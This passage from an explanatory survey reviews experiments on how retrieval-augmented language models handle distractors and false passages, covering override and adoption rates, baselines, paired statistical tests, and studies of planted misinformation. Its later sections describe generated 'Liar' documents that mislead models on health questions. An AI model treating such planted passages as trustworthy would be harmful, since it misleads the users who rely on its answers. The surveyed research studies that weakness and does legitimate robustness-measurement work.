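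Context length is mainly a problem when passages are appended rather than replaced. Cuconasu and colleagues left out settings where adding random documents would have pushed some prompts past the model's input limit, because those prompts could have lost text. To separate the effect of length from that of falsehood, an experimenter who appends false passages can run a second condition with the same number of distractors of similar length. Length also needs checking when passages are replaced, since two passages seldom have the same number of words, so Yigit-Sert cut the clean passages to their first three or four sentences.

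A single correction for length would not work across a whole sweep, because the effect of length can reverse as the noise level changes. Zhang and colleagues found that shorter retrieved content helped at low noise and longer content helped at high noise.

Order is easier to handle. In the same tests, Llama-3.1 8B was insensitive to the position of the documents, but Qwen-2.5 7B did worse when the relevant ones were in the middle. If the false passages always came last, a sweep with Qwen would partly measure the effect of position. Yigit-Sert shuffled the passages with a fixed random seed, which makes the order reproducible and prevents a systematic bias over many questions. With only three passages, one could also test the passage that differs from the other two in each position.

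It also helps to keep the remaining passages the same from one ratio to the next. If the experimenter draws ten new passages at every step, an answer may change because an obscure gold passage replaced a clear one. Using a fixed set of passages for each question and swapping one per step avoids this.

The number of distinct false answers matters too, since false passages that disagree, like those about *Beverly Hills Cop*, oppose the gold ones less strongly. In the dataset built for *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 generated a wrong answer separately for each misinformation document. If the true figure is 8%, one document may give 15% and another 3%. If both gave 15%, the false documents would agree, but none of the three ratios would change. A sweep can control for this by planting one false answer per question, or by deliberately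 varying the number of false answers and reporting it. The same dataset's misinformation documents also contain subtle signs of unreliability, which give a model a clue that simply swapping the answer in a passage would not.

The last confound, whether repeated passages are copies or independent, is the hardest to interpret. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of supplying the same fact up to five times: exact copies of one document, rewordings of it by a language model, and documents from different genres, such as news and blogs. The facts concerned invented events, so the models could not answer from parametric knowledge. They tested instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. Copies and rewordings did not significantly improve the answers,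 while documents from different genres improved correctness by 17% to 47%.

A diverse set is more likely to include a document that states the answer plainly, which could explain the gain. Ross and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's exact wording or a close match, and report that the benefit of diverse documents did not depend on such matches. Seven reworded gold passages, as in *Magic Mushroom*, may help a model much less than seven independent ones.

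However, their experiment had no false passages, and repetition seems to matter more when passages conflict. Ross and colleagues cite work by Schuster and others in which exact repetition of one source swayed models as strongly as a genuine majority of sources. According to *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), that work covered 13 open-weight models and showed that repetition can reverse a preference for the more credible source. An experimenter who compares three copies of one false passage with three independent gold passages therefore can't fairly attribute the result to the 0.5 false share. Both groups should come from the same number of original documents, and the experimenter should report that number beside the number of passages.

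### Four measures of the answers

For N questions at one mixture, let T, F, U and A be the numbers of true answers, planted false answers, other wrong answers and abstentions, so that T + F + U + A = N. Three of the usual measures follow directly:

accuracy = T / N

false-answer adoption = F / N

abstention rate = A / N

The override rate needs a second run of the same questions without retrieval. Yigit-Sert, who calls it the parametric override rate, sets Pᵢ = 1 if the model answers question i correctly without passages and Rᵢ = 1 if it answers correctly with them. Then

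override rate = (number of questions with Pᵢ = 1 and Rᵢ = 0) / (number of questions with Pᵢ = 1)

An abstention also gives Rᵢ = 0, so a model that often abstains when passages conflict can have a high override rate without ever repeating a false claim.

The counts in the following table are invented. They show two models that answer the same 100 questions from the same mixture.

| Invented counts for 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
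|---|---|---|
| True answer with retrieval | 60 | 60 |
| Planted false answer | 30 | 4 |
| Other wrong answer | 5 | 11 |
| Abstention | 5 | 25 |
| Correct without retrieval | 70 | 50 |
| Correct without retrieval but not with it | 22 | 5 |

Both models have an accuracy of 60%, but they differ in ways that score doesn't show. Model A gives the planted answer to 30% of the questions and model B to 4%, so someone who plans to publish the answers unchecked would much prefer model B. With the passages, model A lost 22 of its 70 correct answers, an override rate of 31%, and gained 12, so its accuracy fell by ten points. Model B lost 5 of its 50, an override rate of 10%, and gained 15, so its accuracy rose by ten points.

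Real scores also depend on how the experimenter classifies each response. Chen and colleagues counted a response as accurate if it contained the exact text of the answer. If the answer is 86 billion, that rule accepts "some sources say 86 billion, but the correct figure is 97 billion" as a true answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 award each response 0, 1, 3 or 5 points and rescaled the total. Their score should not be read as T / N, because a 60 could mean that 60% of answers were fully correct or that all of them were partly correct.

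The measured abstention rate is even more sensitive to the scoring rule. When Chen and colleagues gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT only distractors, it produced the required refusal sentence for 24.67% of the English questions. When they had ChatGPT judge whether each response was a refusal, the rate rose to 45%. For the Chinese questions, it rose from 5.33% to 43.33%. The model was evidently declining in its own words, and strict matching counted those responses as failures.

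### The no-retrieval baseline

Without a baseline, an error under retrieval has several possible explanations. The model may have known the answer and dropped it because of a false passage, or it may never have known it. In Yigit-Sert's sample of 100 questions, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly without retrieval and Llama-3.1 8B answered 49. The other 26 and 51 can contribute to accuracy but not to the override rate. (The override rates published for Llama correspond to 48 questions rather than 49, a discrepancy too small to affect the conclusions.)

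Two accuracy figures for the same questions set a minimum for the override rate. If a model is correct on a share B without retrieval and on a smaller share C with it, the rate is at least (B − C) / B. In the English-language test by Chen and colleagues, ChatGPT answered 89% of questions correctly without documents and 9% with false ones, so its override rate was at least 80/89, or about 90%. The rate of false-answer adoption remains unknown because these figures do not separate planted answers from other errors and refusals.

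Adoption also needs a baseline, measured without retrieval. Yigit-Sert took the questions from TruthfulQA, a collection designed around common misconceptions, and a model may give a popular wrong answer even with no passage in its prompt. If it gives the planted answer to 8% of questions without retrieval and to 30% with it, the passages account for 22 of the 30 percentage points.

The baseline can understate what a model knows. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 16.3 without retrieval but abstained on 65.6% of the questions, some of which it might have answered correctly if required to answer. The baseline can also overstate knowledge, because language models' answers are partly random. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 80% of attempts. One correct answer puts the question in the set used to calculate the override rate, but the model would fail a second attempt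 20% of the time even without passages, and the experimenter would wrongly count those failures as overrides. Repeating the baseline and keeping only the questions that the model gets right every time removes most of this error.

A run with only gold passages is a useful second reference. GPT-4o lost 38% of the answers it had known even when all three passages came from the clean set, so misinformation cannot explain every override in Yigit-Sert's mixed prompts. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) requires both references, one without evidence and one with exactly the evidence needed, and separates out two of its datasets because they lack them. With both, one can calculate how much of the benefit of retrieval survives in a mixture. If accuracy is 40% without passages, 90% with only gold passages and 65% with a mixture, half of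 the benefit survives.

The baseline can also determine which response counts as correct. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) requires a model that answers correctly without retrieval to stay correct whatever it retrieves. A model that can't answer correctly without retrieval must give the correct answer if the passages contain it and abstain otherwise. This standard is sensible for gold passages and distractors, but too strict for some sets of conflicting passages. For example, if a model can't answer without retrieval and receives one gold passage and nine false ones, it may have no basis for choosing the gold one.

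### Comparing the same questions

Questions differ greatly in difficulty, so a sweep should test the same questions with every mixture. Ross and colleagues had 2,756 questions but limited their main analysis to the 1,900 that had suitable documents for all conditions. Otherwise, the questions tested with five documents in the prompt might have been easier than those tested with one.

The statistical test should use the pairing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accuracy falls from 60 to 50 out of 100 between two ratios. If the two groups contained different questions, chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly 15% of the time. If they contained the same questions, and 12 answers changed from right to warong while 2 changed from wrong to right, that probability would be about 1%. The second figure comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose outcome changed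 and tests whether the changes are split evenly between the two directions.

Pairing can also show that an apparent gain is weak. *RouteDRAG* reports that a search agent beat a single-retrieval system by 1.00 percentage point on DocBench. Of the 1,102 questions, only the agent was right on 34 (3.09%), and only the single-retrieval system was right on 23 (2.09%). If the two systems were equally accurate, McNemar's test gives a probability of nearly 20% for an imbalance at least this large, so the gain may well be due to chance.

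Cochran's Q test extends the same idea to more than two mixtures. Yigit-Sert applied it to the four mixtures and found a significant difference for both models (p = 0.004 for GPT-4o and 0.0027 for Llama-3.1 8B). The test shows that accuracy was not equal across the mixtures, but it does not show where accuracy dropped. To claim a threshold between one false passage and two, the experimenter would have to compare those two mixtures directly and allow for the number of comparisons made.

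## What happens when distractors crowd out gold passages

When a prompt contains only gold passages and distractors, nothing in it supports a wrong answer. If accuracy still falls as distractors replace gold passages, the cause could be either the loss of evidence or the distractors.

### The 2023 sweep

Chen and colleagues ran an early sweep of noise ratios in 2023, using the news questions in RGB. Each prompt contained five documents, so raising the noise ratio by 0.2 replaced one gold document with a distractor. The table gives the accuracy of three of their six models on the English questions. "ChatGPT" is gpt-3.5-turbo, and the other two are small open models.

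| Noise ratio | Gold documents | ChatGPT | Qwen-7B-Chat | ChatGLM2-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 96.33% | 94.33% | 91.33% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 94.67% | 91.67% | 89.67% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 94.00% | 91.00% | 83.00% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 90.00% | 87.67% | 77.33% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 76.00% | 73.67% | 57.33% |

ChatGPT lost about 6 points as the number of gold documents fell from five to two, and another 14 when only one remained. Five of the six models had their largest drop at that last step. When several documents contained the answer, the model needed to use only one of them, so this pattern does not necessarily show robustness to noise followed by a collapse.

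Spare gold documents could account for much of the flat part of the curve, according to a rough calculation. With one gold document, ChatGPT failed on 24% of the questions. If it had the same independent chance of failing to use each gold document, it would fail on about 6% of questions with two (0.24²) and 1.4% with three. Its actual error rates were 10% and 6%, so the spare documents helped less than independent ones would. The paper does not report ChatGPT's score with one gold document alone, so this calculation cannot show how much of the 24% is due to the four distractors.

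The wrong answers suggest that distractors caused some of the errors. When asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, ChatGLM2-6B gave the company's automotive revenue, $16.86 billion, instead of its total revenue, $18.76 billion. It also gave the name of Apple's headset as "Apple Reality Pro", a name used in articles written before the launch, although a gold document contained the correct name, Vision Pro. Those articles arguably support a wrong answer, so RGB's "noise" probably includes a few weak false passages.

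Accuracy fell at lower noise ratios when a question had two parts, such as who won the Super Bowl's most valuable player award in 2022 and in 2023. ChatGPT answered 55% of these questions correctly in English with no noise, 51% at a noise ratio of 0.2 and 34% at 0.4. Such a question may need a separate document for each part, so the model has fewer relevant documents to spare. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the evidence for one part acts as noise for the other. In 28% of the errors they examined from ChatGLM2-6B, the model gave the answer to one part as the answer to both.

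### False documents and a warning

In the paper's separate test with false documents, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 89% to 9% on the English questions and from 91% to 17% on the Chinese questions. Qwen-7B-Chat's accuracy on the Chinese questions fell from 77% to 12%.

These models had been warned that the documents might contain factual errors. If they found any, they were to say so in a set sentence and then give the correct answer. ChatGPT produced the sentence for 8% of the English questions. When ChatGPT judged whether the responses pointed out an error, the figure was 7%. The paper reports that the model corrected 57.14% of the errors it detected, but with 100 English questions this almost certainly means four out of seven.

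Every run included the warning, so the test cannot show whether it helped, but a general warning was far from enough for these models. The instruction also told them to answer with the help of the documents, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people normally use retrieval on the assumption that the model lacks the knowledge and the documents supply it.

### Adding distractors to one gold passage

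Cuconasu and colleagues isolated the effect of distractors by keeping one gold passage in the prompt and adding distractors, which were highly ranked search results that did not contain the answer. They used 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. When the gold passage was next to the question, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023, answered 56.4% correctly with no distractors, 42.8% with one, 38.0% with four and 37.8% with eighteen.

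Distractors do harm even when the gold passage stays, though in these tests the first few caused nearly all of the harm. Going from one distractor to eighteen raised the noise ratio from 0.5 to 0.95 but lowered accuracy by only 5 more points. Moving the gold passage mattered more. With eighteen distractors, accuracy was 23.5% when the gold passage came first, furthest from the question, and 18.0% when it was in the middle. The prompt and output limit used in these tests later proved to distort results, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

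### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Distractors differ in how likely they are to mislead a model. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure this for one passage at a time. They give the model a question q and an irrelevant passage p, and instruct it to answer from the passage or output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage contains no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does not abstain:

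DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the experimenter can calculate this score without having the model write an answer. A score near 0 means the model almost always abstains, and a score near 1 means it almost always answers anyway.

One question in the paper is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a distractor stating that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The distractor scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. When Falcon-3-3B received the gold passage followed by the distractor, it answered "Smokey and the Bandit II", even though the distractor states that this belief is wrong.

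Amiraz and colleagues checked that the score predicts errors in ordinary prompts by adding one distractor to the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions. They tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and averaged over both orders of the two passages. A "weak" distractor, with a score below 0.2, reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. A "hard" one, with a score above 0.8, reduced it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Even the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor.

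The score is also high when a model ignores the instruction and answers from parametric knowledge, even if the passage had no influence. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this would affect all passages for a question about equally, so their ranking remains valid. That is reasonable within a question, but the same cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 apply to every question. The hard group may also include some false passages, because the researchers removed any passage that contained or implied the correct answer but describe no filter for passages that support a wrong one.

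Their conclusion that the distracting effect is an intrinsic property of the passage and depends little on the model is too strong. *Beyond Relevance*, a shorter account of the same work by Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, gives rank correlations between models of 0.47 to 0.76. Passages that are more misleading for one model thus tend to be more misleading for others, but the song example shows that a given passage can mislead one model much more easily than another.

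### Why better retrievers return worse distractors

Amiraz and colleagues found that, for every retrieval method they tested, irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting on average than those further down. When they added a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each passage together and reorders the results, the irrelevant passages in the top positions were even more distracting on average.

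A stronger retriever probably returns more harmful distractors because it filters out the obviously irrelevant passages. The distractors that remain are those that most resemble passages with the answer, and this resemblance also misleads the language model. Cuconasu and colleagues found some evidence of this when they selected distractors with ADORE, a retriever trained to reject irrelevant passages that resemble relevant ones. With one distractor, Llama 2's accuracy was 40.7% using ADORE and 42.8% using Contriever, their usual retriever. *Haystack Engineering* (2025), a benchmark study of long contexts, also found that the retrieval strategy strongly affects which distractors appear and in what order.

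A better retriever can still improve the whole system because it finds more gold passages. In the tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, BM25 put a passage containing the answer among its top four for 52% of questions, compared with 48% for Contriever, and Llama 2 answered more accurately with BM25's results. A better retriever's distractors are more harmful on average, but there may be fewer of them.

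### Training on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues also used hard distractors as training data. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used ordinary search results, and another used reranked results. In the third, "hard" set, half the prompts contained one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages available, and the other half contained the five most distracting passages and no relevant ones.

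The reported gain of "up to 7.5%" is in percentage points. It comes from Llama-3.2-3B on the WebQA questions, where the model scored 49.7% when trained on the hard set and 42.1% when trained on ordinary results. Most of the improvement was on prompts with no relevant passage, where accuracy rose from 20.7% to 35.0%. On prompts with one, it rose from 55.1% to 58.7%. The benefit was less consistent for Llama-3.1-8B. On the PopQA questions, that model scored slightly lower overall when trained on the hard set than on the reranked set, and 4 points lower when the prompt contained a relevant passage.

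The hard set also has more prompts with no relevant passage. Half its prompts lack one, compared with about 30% for the other two methods, as inferred from the published test scores. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice at answering without evidence rather than from the difficulty of the distractors. Training also rewards the correct answer on these prompts, which encourages the model to use its parametric knowledge. A developer who wants a system to abstain when evidence is missing would need different training examples.

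### Can unrelated passages help?

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that passages drawn at random from Wikipedia could raise accuracy. Placing four random passages before the gold one raised the accuracy of MPT, another 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, from 21.5% to 29.3%. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 48.6% with one random passage but rose to 58.6% with fourteen. Falcon's fell from 43.3% to 37.0% with eight. When the fourteen random passages came between the gold passage and the question instead, Llama 2's accuracy dropped to 35.3%.

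The paper's best-known figure, a gain of up to 35%, comes from a different experiment, in which the prompt contained search results that did not necessarily include a gold passage. Llama 2 answered 18.7% of the questions correctly with four passages from Contriever, and 25.3% with fifteen random passages added. That is a relative gain of 35%, or about 7 percentage points. Passages from Reddit and strings of random words also helped, so the content of the added text is very unlikely to have caused the gain. Cuconasu and colleagues tentatively suggested that a model sometimes concentrates its attention on too few tokens and produces poor output, and that extra text prevents this.

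Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and then tested whether the experimental settings had caused them. The original experiments compressed the models to 4-bit precision and gave them raw text without a chat template, the formatting that marks the parts of a conversation for a chat model. The instruction asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained one, and the software cut off every response after 15 tokens. Under these conditions, Llama 2 answered only 56% of questions even when its prompt contained only the gold passage, so there was a lot of room for improvement unrelated to noise.

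Mazuryk and colleagues changed the settings one after another, at 16-bit precision, with the gold passage next to the question. The table shows accuracy with the gold passage alone and with fourteen random passages added.

| Settings | Llama 2, gold alone | Llama 2, 14 random | Llama 3, gold alone | Llama 3, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.9% | 61.0% | 14.6% | 67.9% |
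| With chat template | 9.1% | 22.9% | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| With template and 100-token limit | 54.7% | 68.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| With template, 100-token limit and new instruction | 81.3% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

Under the original settings, random passages appeared to help Llama 3 greatly, mainly by changing whether it wrote an answer at all. With the gold passage alone, 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by part of the instruction. With the chat template, both models often began with a phrase such as "Here is the answer" and reached the 15-token limit before giving it.

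Whether random passages help or hurt seems to depend on the output limit and the instruction. With the chat template alone, random passages lowered Llama 3's score by about 32 points, but after the limit was raised, they increased it by 3 points. Llama 2 still gained 14 points at the higher limit, but with the gold passage alone, 51.7% of its wrong answers, or about 23% of all its answers, contained the refusal code "NO-RES". Some of these were refusals, while others gave an answer and then added the code. The new instruction dropped both the code and the request for five tokens, and Llama 2's gain disappeared. Because both changed together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects, though the frequency of "NO-RES" in the wrong answers suggests that the code was responsible.

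Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, with about 7 billion parameters each, did worse with random passages even under the original prompt and limit. But with another instruction, which allowed the reply "Unsure about answer", Qwen2.5's score rose from 76.1% to 78.4% when fourteen random passages were added, while the other four models declined slightly or moderately.

The paper is less convincing on numerical precision. It states that the effect persists at 16 bits, so compression was not the main cause. This is true of MPT, but Llama 2 at 16 bits fell from 60.9% to 53.6% with fourteen random passages in one set of results and stayed level in another. Neither set reproduced its small original gain.

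Mazuryk and colleagues also did not rerun the experiment behind the 35% figure with the new settings. In that experiment, the four retrieved passages included the answer for 48% of questions, but Llama 2 answered only 19% correctly. The same output failures could easily explain part of this gap, so they probably also explain the gain from random passages, though only a new run could confirm this.

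If a system lets the model answer at normal length, there is little reason to add random text or to worry about it. With the new instruction, fourteen random passages, a noise ratio of 0.93, reduced the accuracy of the five models by only 0.2 to 2.6 points. One hard distractor, a noise ratio of 0.5, reduced accuracy by 6 to 12 points in the models tested by Amiraz and colleagues. The prompts differed, but both experiments used Natural Questions, and the difference is large enough to suggest that the kind of distractor matters more than the ratio.

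### Newer models and longer contexts

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard distractors in contexts of 128,000 tokens. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen3-Next-80B on four sets of questions. Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose to 10%, then declined only marginally as it rose further.

This is almost the reverse of RGB's curve, which was nearly flat at first and fell most at the end, probably because the experiments were designed differently. RGB removed gold documents, which hurt performance most when no spare gold documents remained. *The First Drop of Ink* varied the text around the evidence, where a few near misses may be enough to mislead the model. Its first step was also large, since 10 per cent of 128,000 tokens is 12,800, enough for nearly a hundred 100-word passages.

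*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of topic and length, using more recent models. Each of its 270 questions refers to one long document. The models received this document alone, with two or four others on a similar topic, or with two or four chosen without regard to topic. The unrelated documents came from the similar-topic sets for other questions, which kept the lengths similar. The table gives the results for four added documents, a noise ratio of 0.8.

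| Model | Source document alone | With 4 random documents | With 4 hard documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

For gpt-5-mini, hard documents did more harm than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the tests with two and four documents (p = 0.016). Gemini barely changed. The gaps are small (4 points is 11 questions), and each result comes from a single run. The hard contexts were longer, by a median of about 6% with four documents and 11% with two, which may explain a little of the difference. The prompt allowed the reply "Not answerable", which counted as wrong, so some of the lost points may come from models declining to answer rather than answering incorrectly.

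Ordinary search results can still make a newer model's answers worse than they would be without retrieval. In *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave the top five BM25 passages to Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. On the multi-step questions of ComplexWebQuestions, retrieval lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 38.2 to 31.7 and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 42.0 to 39.9. Averaged over all four question sets, retrieval raised their scores by 5 and 9 points, respectively. The mixture of passages in these search results is unknown, so the losses cannot be attributed to a particular noise ratio.

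None of these studies repeats RGB's sweep on a model from 2026. The shape of the old curve should still hold wherever distractors replace all but one of several gold passages, because it depends partly on redundancy, but its numbers should not be applied to newer models. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) lost 20 points at a ratio of 0.8, where it had lost four of its five gold documents. At the same ratio, the models in *MUDDLE* kept their only gold document and lost between 1 and 6 points to hard distractors.

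## What happens when false passages replace gold ones

A distractor takes a place that a gold passage could have had. A false passage does the same and also gives the model a wrong answer to copy, so accuracy should fall faster when false passages replace gold ones than when distractors do. Experiments mostly confirm this, but results can differ greatly between two prompts with the same misinformation ratio, depending on how the false passages present the wrong answer and how reliably the model answers correctly without retrieval.

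### From none to three false passages

Yigit-Sert had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024, answer 100 TruthfulQA questions using three passages, of which none, one, two or three were false. The clean passages came from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false ones after being told to give confident, encyclopaedic-sounding explanations that differed subtly from the correct answer. The table gives the override rates and the number of known answers each rate implies.

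| False passages out of three | GPT-4o override rate | Answers lost, of 74 | Llama-3.1-8B override rate | Answers lost, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.378 | 28 | 0.417 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.419 | 31 | 0.479 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.459 | 34 | 0.583 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.568 | 42 | 0.563 | 27 |

Both models lost more answers when the prompt contained false passages, but the increase was modest. With three false passages and no clean ones, GPT-4o still answered 32 of its 74 known questions correctly. Llama lost one fewer answer with three false passages than with two, but that difference is too small to interpret, and its curve may have levelled off.

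The number of false passages needed to change the answer varied by question. In the paper's examples, the answer to the neuron question changed to 97 billion when two of the three passages were false. Another question asked for the surname of a Republican politician called Donald, and the expected answer was Rumsfeld. The answer stayed the same with two false passages and changed to "Trump" only with three. None of the mixtures shown changed the answer that Harvard University is older than Newton's laws of motion.

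The paper describes a sharp break for Llama between one false passage and two, but the difference is only five questions. Even if no other answers changed, McNemar's exact test gives a probability of about 6% that all five would change in the same direction by chance, and any changes in the opposite direction would raise that probability. GPT-4o's largest drop, eight correct answers, came when the last clean passage was replaced.

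Yigit-Sert also concludes that Llama is the more vulnerable model. This holds at intermediate numbers of false passages, but GPT-4o's override rate rose more overall, by 19 percentage points from zero to three false passages, compared with 15 for Llama. The comparison is also slightly uneven because Llama had written the false passages it read.

### Losses without any false passage

The first row of the table is the hardest to explain. GPT-4o lost 28 known answers when none of its passages was supposed to be false, only 14 fewer than when all of them were. Even if the clean passages had helped it answer all 26 questions it had missed without retrieval, its accuracy would have been 72%, below the 74% it reached with no passages.

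A likely cause is how Yigit-Sert chose the clean passages. Yigit-Sert used BM25 to rank Wikipedia paragraphs by the words they shared with the question and its correct answer. The prompt included the first three or four sentences of each of the top three paragraphs. Nobody checked by hand that these passages contained the answer. A paragraph can share many words with a question and its answer without connecting the two, and shortening it may have removed the sentence that connected them. Yigit-Sert acknowledges that the passages may contain noise or incomplete evidence.

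Some of the "clean" passages were therefore probably distractors. If a prompt contained one false passage and two distractors, the false share of answer-bearing passages was 1, although the misinformation ratio was only a third. This weakens the paper's Poison Ratio Curve. Accuracy across all 100 questions falls for both models as the misinformation ratio rises, but it is unclear how many gold passages accompanied the false ones at any point on the curve.

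### Confidence Inflation

Yigit-Sert also scored how assertive the answers were. A hedged answer received 0, a neutral one 1 and a definitive one 2. Confidence Inflation compares the averages for wrong answers to questions that the model had known:

confidence inflation = mean confidence of wrong answers with the mixture − mean confidence of wrong answers with clean passages

With three false passages, the result was 1.607 for GPT-4o and 1.591 for Llama. With one false passage, it was 1.165 for GPT-4o and 0.873 for Llama. The paper gives no values for two false passages.

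These are large differences on a scale that ends at 2, and they help explain the losses with clean passages. No average can exceed 2, so GPT-4o's wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged less than 0.4, and at least 60% of them must have scored 0. Most of these "overrides" were therefore hedged or uncertain replies, as one would expect from a model that had to use passages without the answer. Only a minority can have been confident switches to a wrong answer.

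Adding one false passage made GPT-4o miss only three more answers it knew, but its wrong answers became far more assertive. The false passage probably supplied a definite answer to some questions on which the model would otherwise have hedged. The added assertiveness may matter more to users than the three extra errors, because they are more likely to check a hedged answer.

The evidence for this shift is thin. Each condition's average comes from a few dozen wrong answers, and the paper doesn't report using a second rater or hiding from the rater which passages the model had received. The false passages were also written to sound confident, so an answer that closely followed one would sound confident even if the model was uncertain. A study that also planted hedged false passages could separate the effect of the passages' tone from the model's own confidence.

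### False documents on health questions

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used both documents that people had published and generated ones. They took two sets of questions from TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. One set has 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments, and the other has 27 about treatments for other conditions, such as duct tape for warts. The correct answer to each question depends on whether the treatment works according to medical evidence.

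Human assessors had graded web documents for TREC as helpful or harmful, roughly equivalent to gold and false passages. Amirshahi and colleagues added false documents that language models had written by six methods for earlier research. The most effective were "Liar" documents, which the model wrote from scratch to support a wrong answer it was given along with the question. The table shows how often two models correctly answered the plainly worded questions with one document or none.

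| Context | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| One helpful document | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| One harmful web document | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| One Liar document | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

The misinformation ratio is 1 in both of the last two rows, but GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions was 38% with real harmful documents and 4% with Liar documents. It was 63% with documents made by paraphrasing existing misinformation. A Liar document supports the wrong answer to the exact question asked, while a web page with bad advice may be vaguer or cover several topics. A model can therefore look far more robust in a sweep with weak false passages than in one with strong false passages at the same ratios.

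All six models in this test, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models, were least accurate with Liar documents on the general health questions, scoring between 0.4% and 4.4%. The newest model was GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its results suggest that a year of progress after GPT-4o had not removed the problem, but they may not hold for 2026 models.

Without documents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were about equally accurate on the two sets of questions, so prior knowledge alone does not explain their greater resistance on COVID-19. The other four models were 9 to 29 percentage points more accurate on the COVID-19 questions without documents, which may explain part of their greater resistance. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more carefully against misinformation about the pandemic. A model may also be less likely to change an answer when its training data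 discussed the topic at length. Each set has so few questions that a handful of unusually easy or hard ones could also account for part of the gap.

### Adding one helpful document

In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 received one helpful and one false document together. On general health questions whose wording already leaned towards the right answer, accuracy was 1.7% with a Liar document alone. Adding a helpful document raised it to 39.1% when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second. With another type of generated document, modelled on harmful web pages about the same question, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 41.1% and 48.8% in the same two orders.

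Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that helpful evidence can preserve robustness, and a single helpful document did make a large difference. But GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of these questions correctly with no documents, and only about half as many when it retrieved one helpful document and one Liar document. Its parametric knowledge and the correct document together were often not enough to counter the false one.

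Some of the remaining failures may be less serious than they look. Another language model classified the stance of each response, and only responses whose stance matched the reference counted as correct. A reply that called the evidence mixed would presumably have failed, although that is a defensible response to two conflicting documents. At 45% accuracy, the model may therefore have adopted the false claim in fewer than 55% of cases.

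The paper also tested larger, unbalanced contexts of ten segments, each up to 512 words long. Combined with the results for single and paired documents, these results give a rough curve for GPT-4.1 on general health questions whose wording again leaned towards the right answer.

| Context | False share of answer-bearing passages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One helpful document | 0 | 97.4% |
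| Eight helpful segments, then two Liar segments | 0.2 | 100% |
| One helpful and one Liar document | 0.5 | 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on order |
| Eight Liar segments, then two helpful segments | 0.8 | 4.35% |
| One Liar document | 1 | 1.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed near either end of this range but fell sharply in the middle. The curve is much steeper than Yigit-Sert's, probably because the gold documents were better and the false ones more persuasive. The five contexts also differ in length and number of passages, so the mixture is not the only thing that varies. The percentages for the ten-segment contexts are consistent with a total of 23 questions, in which case 4.35% would be one correct answer.

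Two helpful segments among ten protected the model far less than one helpful document out of two. A gold passage therefore does not always protect the model when enough strong false passages surround it. Position probably does not explain the difference, because the helpful segments came last in the unfavourable context, and the single helpful document had protected the model better in second place than in first.

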